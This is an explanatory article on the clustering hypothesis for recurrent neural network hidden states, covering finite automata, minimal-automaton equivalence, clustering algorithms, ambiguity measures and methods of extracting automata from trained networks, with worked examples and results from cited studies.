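# The clustering hypothesis for the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

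## What is a hidden state, and how could it resemble the state of a machine?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a string of 0s and 1s, one element at a time. Between elements it keeps a hidden state, a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that holds all it retains of the sequence so far. The clustering hypothesis is the conjecture that, once the network has learned a task, these vectors fall into groups, and that the inputs leading to any one group are equivalent for the task. If so, an analyst can treat each group as one state of a small finite machine, and then read and check that machine instead of the network.

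Recurrent networks were a standard tool for machine translation and speech recognition in the mid-2010s. Transformers, which access the whole sequence directly instead of compressing it into one vector, have since replaced them for most language tasks.

### The recurrent update

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write a single step of a recurrent network as

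$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at position $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before the network reads it, and $h_t$ is the hidden state afterwards. The function $f$ is the same at every step. Training adjusts its weights, which then stay fixed. The network starts from a fixed vector $h_0$, often all zeros, and applies $f$ once for each symbol.

A separate function, the output map, turns the hidden state into an answer, such as "accept" or "reject" for the string so far, or a probability for each possible next symbol. Because the output map receives only $h_t$, any information from the earlier input that matters for a later answer must be stored in that vector.

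The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state with the rule $h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses this version as its baseline. $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $g$ squashes each number into a bounded range, which is −1 to 1 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The input $x_t$ is usually a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the place reserved for the current symbol and 0s elsewhere.

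Four kinds of recurrent network come up repeatedly in work on the hypothesis:

- An Elman network is the plain version. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built it by adding "context units" that hold a copy of the hidden units from the step before.
- A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced, carries a second vector called the memory cell and uses learned gates to control access to it.
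- A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues proposed as a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate cell and uses its gates to blend the old hidden state with a newly computed one.
- A second-order network, common in the 1990s, has weights that act on products of hidden units and input units. With one-hot inputs, this amounts to giving each symbol its own table of weights.

One of Elman's experiments shows that a network with only two hidden units can remember earlier input. The network read a stream of bits and predicted the next one at each step. Every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched, and the other bits were random. After 600 passes through a sequence of 3,000 bits, the network's error dropped at the predictable third bits and stayed high at the random ones. Predicting a third bit requires both of the bits before it, so the network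 had to retain information about the first while reading the second.

For an LSTM, the hidden state here means the hidden vector and the memory cell joined end to end. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) use this convention in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*. It is the sensible one because the next step depends on both vectors, so either alone would leave out part of the memory.

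### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton is a much simpler device for reading strings. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set $F$ of accepting states. The automaton starts in $q_0$ and follows $\delta$ symbol by symbol. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly that language.

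*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives a small example, the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain three 0s in a row. A machine that reads a string one symbol at a time needs only four states to decide whether it belongs: the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0, or two 0s, or three in a row have already appeared.

| State | What the string so far looks like | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
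|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No 0 at the end | B | A | Yes |
| B | One 0 at the end | C | A | Yes |
| C | Two 0s at the end | D | A | Yes |
| D | 000 has occurred somewhere | D | D | No |

State D is a dead state, so once the automaton enters it, the string will be rejected whatever symbols follow. For example, on the string 100010, the automaton starts in A and stays there after the first 1. The three 0s then move it to B, C and D. It stays in D for the remaining 1 and 0, so it rejects the string. If one of those three 0s is removed, the string becomes 10010, and the automaton ends in B and accepts it.

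States A, B and C all output "accept", but the automaton needs all three because they differ in what can safely come next. A more exact notion of "meaning the same thing" is based on this difference.

### Equivalent inputs and the minimal automaton

Two inputs are equivalent if they require the same outputs whatever follows. For a language $L$, this means that strings $u$ and $v$ are equivalent when, for every continuation $w$ (including the empty one), either both $uw$ and $vw$ belong to $L$ or neither does. The strings 1, 01 and 110101 are equivalent in the three-0s language. They have different lengths, but any continuation that gives a string in the language when added to one also does so when added to the others.

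To show that two inputs are not equivalent, it is enough to find one continuation that separates them. The strings 1 and 10 both belong to the language, but adding 00 gives 100, which is still in it, and 1000, which is not. In general:

- The continuation 00 separates inputs that lead to A from inputs that lead to B.
- A single 0 separates inputs that lead to C from those that lead to A or B.
- The empty continuation separates inputs that lead to D from all the rest, since they are already outside the language.

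The inputs therefore divide into exactly four classes, one for each state in the table.

This match between classes and states holds for every regular language. If a correct automaton for the language sends two inputs to the same state, it handles any further symbols identically, so the two inputs must be equivalent. A correct automaton therefore needs at least one state per class. One per class is also enough, because the classes can themselves serve as states. If $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, they remain equivalent when the same symbol is added to both, so a class and a symbol determine the next class. The result is the minimal automaton, the smallest one that accepts the language.

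The same reasoning makes it unique. Any other automaton of that size must also have one state per class, and the classes fix all its transitions, so the two can differ only in the names of their states. This is part of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which also says that a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes. (The language of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s has infinitely many, and needs a stronger device such as a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack for memory.)

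Larger automata can accept the same language. For example, splitting A into one state for "nothing read yet" and another for "the last symbol was 1" gives a five-state automaton that accepts exactly the same strings. Standard algorithms merge such duplicate states to recover the minimal automaton. A neural network may likewise learn a language perfectly and still keep distinctions that the language does not need.

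### Four states against a continuum

A network that accepts or rejects strings has the same parts as an automaton. The initial vector $h_0$ serves as the start state, the update $f$ serves as the transition function, and the output map sorts hidden states into accepting and rejecting. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) observes that such a network is a deterministic state machine, possibly with infinitely many states.

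The network and the automaton differ in how many states they can have. The three-0s automaton has four. The hidden state of a network with eight hidden units can in principle be any point in a region of eight-dimensional space. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the number of possible vectors is finite, but at 32 bits per unit there could be as many as $2^{256}$, too many to list.

The network may also never return to an earlier vector. For example, a toy network with one hidden unit might start at 0 and code the symbol 0 as −1 and the symbol 1 as +1. Each update adds half the old hidden state to half the code for the new symbol. The string 1 then leads to 0.5, 10 to −0.25 and 101 to 0.375, and no two different strings lead to the same number.

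Distances in this toy network are also a poor guide to whether two strings are equivalent. The string 001 leads to 0.125 and 10001 leads to a very close value, about 0.094, but 001 belongs to the three-0s language and no continuation can bring 10001 into it. The string 11 is equivalent to 001 but leads to 0.75, which is much farther away.

This toy network is untrained, but trained networks also visit a great many points. Muškardin and colleagues trained networks on regular languages, including randomly generated ones whose automata had at most 12 states. When they ran 2,000 test words through a network and recorded the hidden states it visited, they obtained about 10,000 different vectors.

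Part of the resemblance between 10,000 vectors and a dozen states follows from the definitions. A network that classifies every string correctly never maps two inequivalent inputs to the same vector. If 10 and 100 led to the same hidden state, then appending a 0 to each would again produce the same hidden state, and so the same answer, and the network would be wrong about either 100 or 1000. Each hidden state that a perfect network visits therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the minimal automaton. But equivalent inputs may lead to many different vectors, which may be close together or scattered, as long as the output map can still classify them correctly at every later step.

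Whether a network's hidden states form clusters is an empirical question. Omlin and Giles trained a second-order network with four hidden units on the three-0s language, ran test strings through it, and plotted the hidden states it visited, with two units per plot. The points tended to cluster. Four units give only six such plots, few enough to inspect by eye, but with hundreds of units an algorithm has to find the clusters.

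### How clustering algorithms group points

A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together into clusters, without using any information about what the points represent. For hidden states, "close" usually refers to straight-line distance. The algorithms differ in how they form clusters and in what the analyst must decide beforehand. *Clustering*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the main ones.

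K-means requires the number of clusters, $k$. It places $k$ centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. The aim is to make the total squared distance between points and their centres small. The result can depend on the starting centres, so analysts often run the procedure several times. It works well for compact, rounded groups but poorly for long or irregular ones.

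DBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. The analyst chooses a radius and a minimum number of points. Any point with at least that many points within the radius counts as a core point. The algorithm builds a cluster by linking core points that lie within the radius of each other, then adding the other points within the radius of a core point. Clusters can have any shape, and there can be any number of them. Points in sparse areas are outliers and belong to no cluster. If the radius is too small, most points become outliers, and if it is too large, separate clusters merge until only one is left. A related algorithm, OPTICS, works over a range of radii.

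Mean shift repeatedly moves each candidate centre to the average of the points in a window around it, so the candidates move towards regions where points are dense. It then discards near-duplicate centres, and those that remain define the clusters. The analyst can set the size of the window, called the bandwidth, by hand or let scikit-learn estimate it from the data. A narrower window generally produces more clusters.

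These choices are easier to make when the correct automaton is known. Muškardin and colleagues had the minimal automaton for each regular language and could set $k$ to its number of states or a multiple of it. An analyst with an unfamiliar network doesn't have this number, and Weiss and colleagues warn that the choice of $k$ can greatly affect the extracted machine, especially if $k$ is too small. With $k = 3$ on the three-0s language, at least one cluster has to mix inputs that belong to different states.

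Another problem with k-means is that it returns $k$ clusters whether or not the data contain any. Suppose 100 points are evenly spaced along a line. With $k = 4$, k-means cuts the line into four stretches of about 25 points each, although the line has no gaps. DBSCAN finds either one cluster or only outliers in the same points, depending on the radius. Mean shift with a narrow window behaves more like k-means. The average of an evenly filled window is already at its centre, so most candidates stay where they are, and the algorithm reports a row of clusters whose number depends mainly on the bandwidth.

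## What exactly does the clustering hypothesis claim?

K-means finds clusters in any set of points, so the hypothesis must claim more than that an algorithm can group a network's visited states. Researchers have stated it in several ways since 1989, some much stronger than others.

### From an observation to a named hypothesis

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. The grammar, which the psychologist Reber had used in learning experiments, consists of numbered nodes joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A path from the start node to the end node spells a valid string, such as TXS or PTVV, so the nodes serve as automaton states. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, and what can follow it depends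 on which arrow the string has taken, so the current letter alone is not enough for a correct prediction.

After training the network on 60,000 strings, the researchers tested it on 70,000 random ones, of which 0.3% were valid. They counted a string as accepted if the network had given each successive letter an activation above 0.3. The network accepted every valid string and rejected the rest. The researchers then recorded its hidden states on a small set of valid strings and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which produces a tree of groups within groups. The hidden states grouped by node, whichever letter the network had just read. Each group also had finer structure. At the last node, for example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups, although the grammar doesn't distinguish between them.

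Cleeremans and colleagues found the match with the nodes only when the network had barely enough hidden units for the task, and noted that a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without it. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) described a network with 15 hidden units. Nodes 4 and 5 still had one group of hidden states each, but nodes 1, 2 and 3 had several, depending on which arrow the string had arrived by. They called the close match in the three-unit network the exception rather than the rule.

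After seeing clusters in the plots of their four-unit network, Omlin and Giles hypothesized that collections of clusters correspond to the states of the automaton the network has learned, and that moves between clusters correspond to its transitions. One state can therefore have several clusters, as nodes 1, 2 and 3 did. They added that the clusters tend to be well separated in networks that perform well on unseen strings. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, also warns against expecting one cluster per state. He suggests that early researchers may have been inclined to look for finite machines inside networks because they had used finite machines to produce the training data.

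The name "clustering hypothesis" comes from Muškardin and colleagues, who define it as the assumption that hidden states tend to form clusters of semantically similar vectors. Their example is a network that judges whether film reviews are favourable. It should pass through the same clusters on "This movie is great" and "This movie is awesome" because the two sentences mean much the same thing.

This example is looser than the hypothesis they tested. For a regular language, "semantically similar" has an exact meaning. Two hidden states are similar if the inputs leading to them are equivalent, and there are no degrees of equivalence. "Great" and "awesome" are only roughly interchangeable, and nobody has a minimal automaton for film reviews that could be used to check whether two sentences are equivalent.

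Papers also differ on the direction of the claim. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the assumption that semantically similar hidden states tend to cluster together. Passive extraction methods, which build an automaton from recorded runs of a network, rely on this assumption. Read strictly, it means that similar vectors share a cluster, whereas the definition from Muškardin and colleagues means that vectors sharing a cluster are similar. The network with 15 hidden units satisfies the definition from Muškardin and colleagues but not the strict reading of Slimi and colleagues, because equivalent strings that reached node 1 by different arrows ended up in different clusters.

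### Five claims that can come apart

The hypothesis combines at least five claims. In the list below, a "lump" is a dense group of visited states surrounded by emptier space, whether or not a clustering algorithm finds it.

- Lumpiness: the visited states form lumps instead of spreading out evenly.
- Purity: each lump holds only hidden states that equivalent inputs lead to.
- Consistency: each input symbol carries the whole of a lump into a single lump.
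- Fewness: there are few lumps, ideally not many more than the minimal automaton has states.
- Learning: training produced the lumps.

A network can satisfy most of these without being lumpy. The toy network that averages its old hidden state with the code for the new symbol (−1 or +1) did badly on the three-0s language, but it suits the language of strings that end in 1. Its hidden state is always positive after a 1 and negative after a 0, so the output map only has to check the sign. The 1,024 strings of length ten lead to 1,024 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, and the gap around 0 is no wider than any other. If an analyst cuts the line at 0, the two halves are pure, and they are consistent because any 1 leads to the positive half and any 0 to the negative half. The minimal automaton also has two states, so fewer than two parts would not work.

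An analyst who knew where to divide the state space could extract a correct automaton from a network whose hidden states form no clusters. Clusters matter when the automaton is unknown, because an algorithm can use the gaps between them to find the right divisions.

Lumps can also be impure, meaning that they mix hidden states from more than one automaton state. In Reber's grammar, the next letter after node 1 is X or S, and the same is true after node 3. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that some networks with three hidden units developed almost identical hidden states for the two nodes, and so could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second. The nodes are not equivalent, because an S after node 3 completes the string, as in TXS, while an S after node 1 does not. A lump covering both nodes would therefore be impure, even though it would give the right prediction for the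 next letter.

Clusters can be consistent and still be impure. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland examined an untrained network, using a smaller version of the grammar. Its hidden states already formed one cluster per letter. These clusters are few, and they are consistent because reading an X takes the network to the X cluster from any state. But the letter S occurs at two places in that grammar with different continuations, and the S cluster contains the hidden states for both.

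Consistency does imply purity if the network also gives the same output for every hidden state in a lump and has learned the task perfectly. Two hidden states in one consistent lump then keep landing in the same lump as each other, whatever symbols follow, so the inputs leading to them must be equivalent, just like inputs that reach the same state in a correct automaton. The untrained network fails the second condition. This result is useful to an analyst who doesn't have the true automaton and so cannot check purity directly, but can check outputs and transitions on test strings.

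A pure lump may be inconsistent, so the converse does not hold. For example, a network that has learned the three-0s language might also keep a trace of the first symbol, which the language does not require. The trace might be strong in state A, which therefore has two lumps, and faint in state B, which has one. The strings 10 and 010 would both lead to the lump for B, but another 1 would take them to different lumps for A because their first symbols differ. The network makes no mistake, but an analyst sees one symbol lead from one cluster to two others. Jacobsson notes that a deterministic network can look random in this way when an analyst records only the cluster and not the exact vector.

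This pattern alone doesn't show whether the first cluster mixes states or the two destinations are duplicates. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use a procedure that can handle both cases. They extract transducers, finite machines that also produce output as they read, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". When a symbol leads from one cluster to conflicting destinations often enough, they train a classifier to split the cluster. Finally, they minimise the machine to remove any duplicates.

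The clusters may not be few, even in a network designed to imitate an automaton. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) set the weights of some Elman networks by hand so that each followed a given automaton. Such a network forms a dense cluster for each transition rather than each state, so it has $|Q| \cdot |\Sigma|$ clusters. The three-0s automaton has four states and two symbols, so its network would have eight clusters: three for A, three for D, and one each for B and C. Whether eight is few enough depends on the analyst's purpose. It is twice the minimum of one per state, but far fewer than the thousands of vectors that a network may visit.

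A stricter approach avoids having to decide how close two hidden vectors must be to count as the same state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a separate state for the hidden vector after each input sequence, and merges two states only when their vectors can no longer be distinguished. Under this criterion, vectors that are close together but distinguishable still count as separate states.

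The claim that networks learn their clusters is separate from the other claims, because the hand-built networks have clusters without any training. The untrained network also has letter clusters, and John Kolen later challenged the 1989 interpretation on similar grounds. To support the learning claim, a researcher has to compare the network before and after training. The training task may also matter. Ginn and colleagues found that training networks only to accept or reject strings did not produce well-separated hidden states on difficult real-world data. They instead trained their networks to predict an output symbol at each step, and penalized large weights in the update to encourage the networks to behave like finite machines.

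### The formal version

To test purity, Muškardin and colleagues run each test word through the network and the minimal automaton at the same time. At every position they record the network's hidden state together with the automaton's current state. Let $H$ be the set of recorded hidden states, $Q$ the set of automaton states and $K$ the set of cluster labels. There are then two functions on $H$:

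- $h_q : H \to Q$ gives the true automaton state for each hidden state.
- $c : H \to K$ gives the cluster in which the algorithm has put it.

The clustering is optimal if there is a third function, $\alpha : K \to Q$, such that

$h_q = \alpha \circ c$

The cluster determines the automaton state through $\alpha$, so all hidden states in a cluster must have the same automaton state. Several clusters can map to the same automaton state. For the eight clusters of the hand-built network, $\alpha$ would map three to A, three to D, and one each to B and C.

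The formula expresses only purity, not the other four claims. Purity is still enough to build a correct machine if the network is perfectly accurate and the sample covers every transition. Suppose a symbol leads from one pure cluster to two others. Both destinations must represent the same automaton state, because all members of the first cluster share a state and the automaton has only one next state for that symbol. The analyst can therefore choose either destination, and the resulting machine will accept the right language.

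For a network that makes mistakes, $h_q$ is a less reliable standard. It gives the state that the correct automaton would be in, which may not match the distinctions the network makes. Mixed clusters could then mean either that the hidden states are poorly organised or that they are well organised for a slightly different language.

### Linear separability

Before clustering the hidden states, Muškardin and colleagues tested whether flat boundaries could separate them by automaton state. They trained two kinds of linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, on hidden states labelled with the true automaton states. If such a classifier makes no errors, the hidden states in the sample are linearly separable.

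This test differs from clustering because the classifier receives the correct labels and a clustering algorithm does not. In the toy network for strings that end in 1, the two states are linearly separable, since a cut at 0 divides them, but the evenly spaced values form no clusters. K-means with $k = 2$ would happen to split the values at 0 and get the right answer. With $k = 3$, the middle cluster would straddle 0 and contain both states equally.

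Clusters can also exist without linear separability. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, whose values form three tight clusters around −1, 0 and 1. The outer two clusters belong to one state and the middle one to another. No single threshold separates the states, but k-means with $k = 3$ can find three pure clusters. Muškardin and colleagues describe the linear classifiers as an upper bound on clustering with linear boundaries. This is true if each state gets a single cluster, but it can fail when there are more clusters than states, as in this example.

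### Measuring how mixed the clusters are

Few real clusterings are perfect, so Muškardin and colleagues need a measure of how far one falls short. Their ambiguity score uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a cluster $k$ containing $n_k$ hidden states, of which $n_{qk}$ belong to automaton state $q$, the ambiguity is

$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k} \log_{|Q|} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k}$

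States that do not occur in the cluster contribute nothing to the score. The score is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state. The logarithm has base $|Q|$, the number of automaton states, so the maximum score is 1. A cluster reaches this maximum when it contains every state in equal shares, as the middle cluster of the toy network does.

For example, suppose the automaton has four states and a cluster of ten vectors has nine from state A and one from state B. Its ambiguity is

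$-(0.9 \log_4 0.9 + 0.1 \log_4 0.1) \approx 0.23$

The score depends on the number of states in the automaton as well as on the mixture. The same nine-to-one split would score about 0.47 with two states and 0.13 with twelve, so scores for different languages are not directly comparable.

The cluster scores can be combined with a plain average, which gives each cluster equal weight, or a weighted average, which counts each cluster in proportion to the number of vectors in it. Suppose the only other cluster in the example holds 90 vectors, all from one state. The plain average is then about 0.12, but the weighted average is about 0.02, because only a tenth of the vectors are in the mixed cluster.

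The plain average can also be lower than the weighted one, when many small pure clusters outnumber a large mixed one. In the 2024 experiments on regular languages, DBSCAN with scikit-learn's default radius had a plain average ambiguity of 0.002 and a weighted average of 0.179. The weighted average is the better measure of how often a cluster label leaves the automaton state uncertain.

Muškardin and colleagues rejected a more common measure, normalised mutual information, which measures how closely two groupings of the same points agree, because it can give a higher score to a mixed clustering with fewer clusters than to a perfect one with extra clusters. In an example with 200 vectors, 50 from each of four states, one clustering splits each state into two equal clusters, giving eight pure clusters. Another has four clusters of 50, each with 48 vectors from one state and two from another,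 and each state supplies one of these stray pairs. With the usual normalisation, which divides by the average entropy of the two groupings, the pure clustering scores 0.80 and the mixed one 0.88. Ambiguity is 0 for the pure clustering and about 0.12 for the mixed one, so it ranks the pure clustering as better.

That order makes more sense for automaton extraction because standard minimisation can merge two clusters that stand for the same state, but it cannot separate two states that the clustering has mixed.

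An ambiguity score means little, however, without the number of clusters. If every vector has its own cluster, each cluster holds one automaton state and the ambiguity is always 0. This would be true even of the evenly spaced values in the toy network, and the clusters would be no easier to read than the original list of vectors. Muškardin and colleagues report both figures, and acknowledge that their most accurate method, mean shift with a narrow window, often hardly grouped the vectors at all. It found an average of 391 clusters for languages whose automata had at most 12 states.

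## How are clusters turned into a finite machine, and what is it for?

Researchers care whether the clustering hypothesis is true mainly because of automaton extraction, which builds a finite machine that imitates a trained network.

### What a finite machine offers

An analyst can draw a small automaton on a page, minimise it, and compare it with another automaton or with a specification. For recurrent networks, some of these tasks have no general solution. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies simple networks that assign probabilities to strings and compute with exact fractions. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether they assign the same probabilities, and that no algorithm can always find the smallest network equivalent to a given one. Standard software for finite automata, by contrast,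 includes efficient algorithms for minimising a machine or intersecting two. The proofs don't strictly apply to networks on real computers, which have finitely many possible states, though far too many to check one by one.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an extracted machine with six states ever accepts a string containing three 0s in a row. The analyst runs it alongside the four-state automaton for the three-0s language and lists every pair of states the two can reach together, of which there are at most 24. If a pair combines an accepting state of the extracted machine with the dead state D, the inputs leading to that pair form a string that the machine wrongly accepts. If there is no such pair, the machine rejects every string containing three 0s in a row, whatever its length. Testing the network on examples could never establish this, because there are infinitely many strings.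 Such an exhaustive search through a finite system is called model checking.

A result about the machine applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) therefore combines model checking with testing. If the search finds a string that breaks the rule, the analyst can run it through the network to check whether the network breaks the rule too. The analyst has no such simple test when the search finds nothing, and has to rely on the match between machine and network.

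Jacobsson separates two measures of an extracted machine. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer for the task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is enough for an analyst who only wants a good model of the data, but explaining the network, verifying it or finding its errors requires fidelity. For those purposes, a machine that corrects the network's mistakes is worse than one that reproduces them.

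### Cutting the space into cells

The algorithm that Omlin and Giles used divides the space of hidden states into equal cells, a step called quantisation, rather than looking for clusters directly. It treats each cell that the network reaches as a state of the finite machine.

1. Divide the range of each of the $N$ hidden units, which runs from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals. This gives $q^N$ cells.
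2. Start from the network's initial vector and make its cell the start state. One hidden unit also serves as the output, and the state is accepting if that unit's value is above 0.5.
3. From this vector, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and see which cell the new vector falls in.
4. If the cell is new, create a state for it and keep the vector that reached it as its representative. If the cell already has a state, add a transition to that state and follow the path no further.
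5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from each new representative, in the order of discovery, until no new cells appear.
6. Minimise the resulting automaton.

With eight hidden units there are 6,561 cells at $q = 3$ and 100 million at $q = 10$. The search is feasible because it visits only cells that the network reaches, and it stops at any cell it has seen before.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the algorithm with a network that has two hidden units and has learned the three-0s language. With $q = 3$, the space is a square divided into nine cells. The initial vector lies in cell 1, which is accepting. From there, a 1 leads back to cell 1 and a 0 leads to cell 2. (The paper's text swaps these two symbols, but a machine that stayed in its start state on 0 would accept 000.) From cell 2, another 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 leads to cell 4. The search then finds two more cells, including a rejecting one for 000,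 and ends with six states, leaving three of the nine cells unused.

The automaton has six states, two more than it needs to recognise the language. For example, cell 4 holds the hidden state for the string 01, which is equivalent to the empty string in cell 1. Minimisation merges such equivalent states and produces the four-state automaton with states A, B, C and D.

The algorithm assumes that every vector in a cell behaves like the first one to arrive. It never follows a second vector from the same cell, so the extracted automaton is always deterministic, even if two vectors in that cell would move to different cells on the same input. Jacobsson points out that a cell can contain both accepting and rejecting vectors, in which case the whole cell takes the label of the first one to arrive.

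The algorithm needs each cell to be pure, meaning that all the hidden states in it correspond to the same automaton state. Lumpiness helps because tight, well-separated clusters are easy to keep in different cells. If a boundary runs through a cluster, the algorithm creates duplicate states, which minimisation removes. If one cell contains parts of two clusters that belong to different automaton states, the machine may be wrong, and the search will not detect the error.

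### Choosing how finely to cut

Different values of $q$ put the boundaries in different places, so they can produce automata that accept different languages. For example, the toy network for strings that end in 1 has a hidden state that starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. With $q = 2$, the boundary falls at 0, and the algorithm extracts the correct two-state automaton if 0 itself is counted as part of the lower half.

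With $q = 3$, the middle cell runs from −1/3 to 1/3. The search starts there and labels the cell "reject", because the empty string does not end in 1. But the string 01 leads to 0.25, which is in the same cell, so the machine rejects a string that the network accepts. With $q = 5$, the machine classifies 01 correctly but wrongly rejects 001, which leads to 0.125. A finer grid is therefore not always better. The machine for $q = 5$ is correct on every string of up to two symbols, so a training set of strings that short would not expose the error.

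Omlin and Giles choose $q$ by trying 2, then 3, and so on, and keeping the first automaton that classifies the whole training set correctly. In their experiments, this was also the consistent automaton with the fewest states. They reason that larger automata tend to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

They tested the rule on a randomly generated language whose minimal automaton has ten states. For each of five training sets, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units, then extracted automata with every $q$ from 2 to 10 and discarded those that misclassified a training string. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 100.

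| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 700 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 300 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |
| 100 | 48.50% | 38.52% | 38.63% |
| 50 | 61.17% | 42.91% | 42.23% |

With 300 or more training strings, the smallest consistent automata made fewer errors than the other automata and far fewer than the networks. With 100 or 50 strings, the networks had learned little, and the choice of $q$ hardly mattered.

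An automaton can outperform the network it came from because it continues from the same representative state each time it enters a cell, so small deviations in the hidden state can't build up over a long string as they can in the network. This improves accuracy but not fidelity to the network. In the top row, the automata are almost always right and the networks are wrong on 4.61% of strings, so they must disagree on about 4.61% of strings. An analyst who model-checked one of these automata would learn a lot about the language but would miss most of the network's errors.

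The method also becomes slow as networks grow. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) tested it on networks with 50 to 150 hidden units, using the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that have long been a benchmark. The three-0s language is the fourth of these. Quantisation gave poor results and took excessively long on the larger networks. Even at $q = 2$, 50 units give about $10^{15}$ cells. The search does not visit them all, but each boundary that passes through a cluster can double the number of pieces the cluster is split into.

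### Clustering before building the machine

A clustering algorithm can instead set the boundaries according to where the hidden states lie. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) recorded the hidden states of second-order networks at every step of every training string, grouped them with k-means, and treated each cluster as a state of the machine. To find a state's transition on a symbol, they set the hidden units to the cluster's centre, applied one update with that symbol, and chose the cluster whose centre was nearest to the result. They then merged equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

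Zeng and colleagues' tasks included four of the Tomita grammars and a vending machine that accepts any sequence of coins worth more than 30 cents. The automata had between two and seven states, but the results were more reliable when $k$, the number of clusters, was large, such as 20. Minimisation can merge the surplus clusters, and they recovered the minimal automata for their tasks this way.

This approach assumes that the members of a cluster behave like their average, which may be a vector that the network never visits. That is reasonable for a small, compact cluster, but the centre of a long, curved one may lie outside it, closer to hidden states of another kind. K-means also produces a machine even when the hidden states don't form separate groups. On the toy network's evenly spaced values, the mixed middle cluster holds about a third of the vectors at $k = 3$ and about one in 21 at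 $k = 21$. A large $k$ therefore limits the damage if the hypothesis is false, but it gives the machine more states.

Zeng and colleagues found that their clusters became unstable on long strings, so they also changed the network to round each hidden unit's value to 0.2 or 0.8 before the next step. The network can then reach only a finite number of vectors, and each one is a state, so k-means is unnecessary. On the three-0s language, the new network used six states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. Training took about 30% more passes through the data on average. This design makes the hypothesis true by construction, but it doesn't help anyone analyse an ordinary network.

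### Text classifiers and probabilities

Both methods described so far try every symbol from every state. That is easy with an alphabet of two symbols, but a collection of film reviews can contain 20,000 different words. The alternative is to run the network on real data and record only the transitions that occur. Jacobsson warns that some transitions may never occur in the data, and others may conflict, with the same symbol leading from one cluster to several different clusters. Some researchers dealt with conflicts by keeping only the most frequent transition.

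In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) kept the conflicting transitions and assigned them probabilities, which produces a probabilistic finite automaton. They extracted such automata from LSTM and GRU classifiers with 512-dimensional hidden states. They grouped the hidden states with k-means and replaced each training text with the sequence of clusters it passed through, followed by its label. They arranged these sequences in a tree and counted how often each branch occurred. An algorithm then merged two points in the tree if they ended in the same cluster and had similar continuations with similar frequencies. The procedure started with two clusters and added one at a time until the automaton reached the level of fidelity the analyst had specified.

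In one example, a favourable film review has nine words left after common ones such as "a" and "to" are removed. When the hidden states are grouped into two clusters, the first three words, "film", "rival" and "live", lead to cluster 1, and the remaining six, beginning with "fine", lead to cluster 0. Following this sequence of clusters through a five-state automaton gives a probability of about 85% that the label is "positive". An analyst can see from this where in the sentence the classification changed.

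Dong and colleagues compared their probabilistic automata with simpler ones built by a method from *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018), which makes each cluster exactly one state and keeps only the most frequent transitions. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, average fidelity was 89% for the probabilistic automata and 64% for the simpler ones. On short IMDB reviews, it was 96% and 62%. The query-based method of Weiss and colleagues did slightly better than the probabilistic automata on artificial languages, but ran out of time on both sets of reviews.

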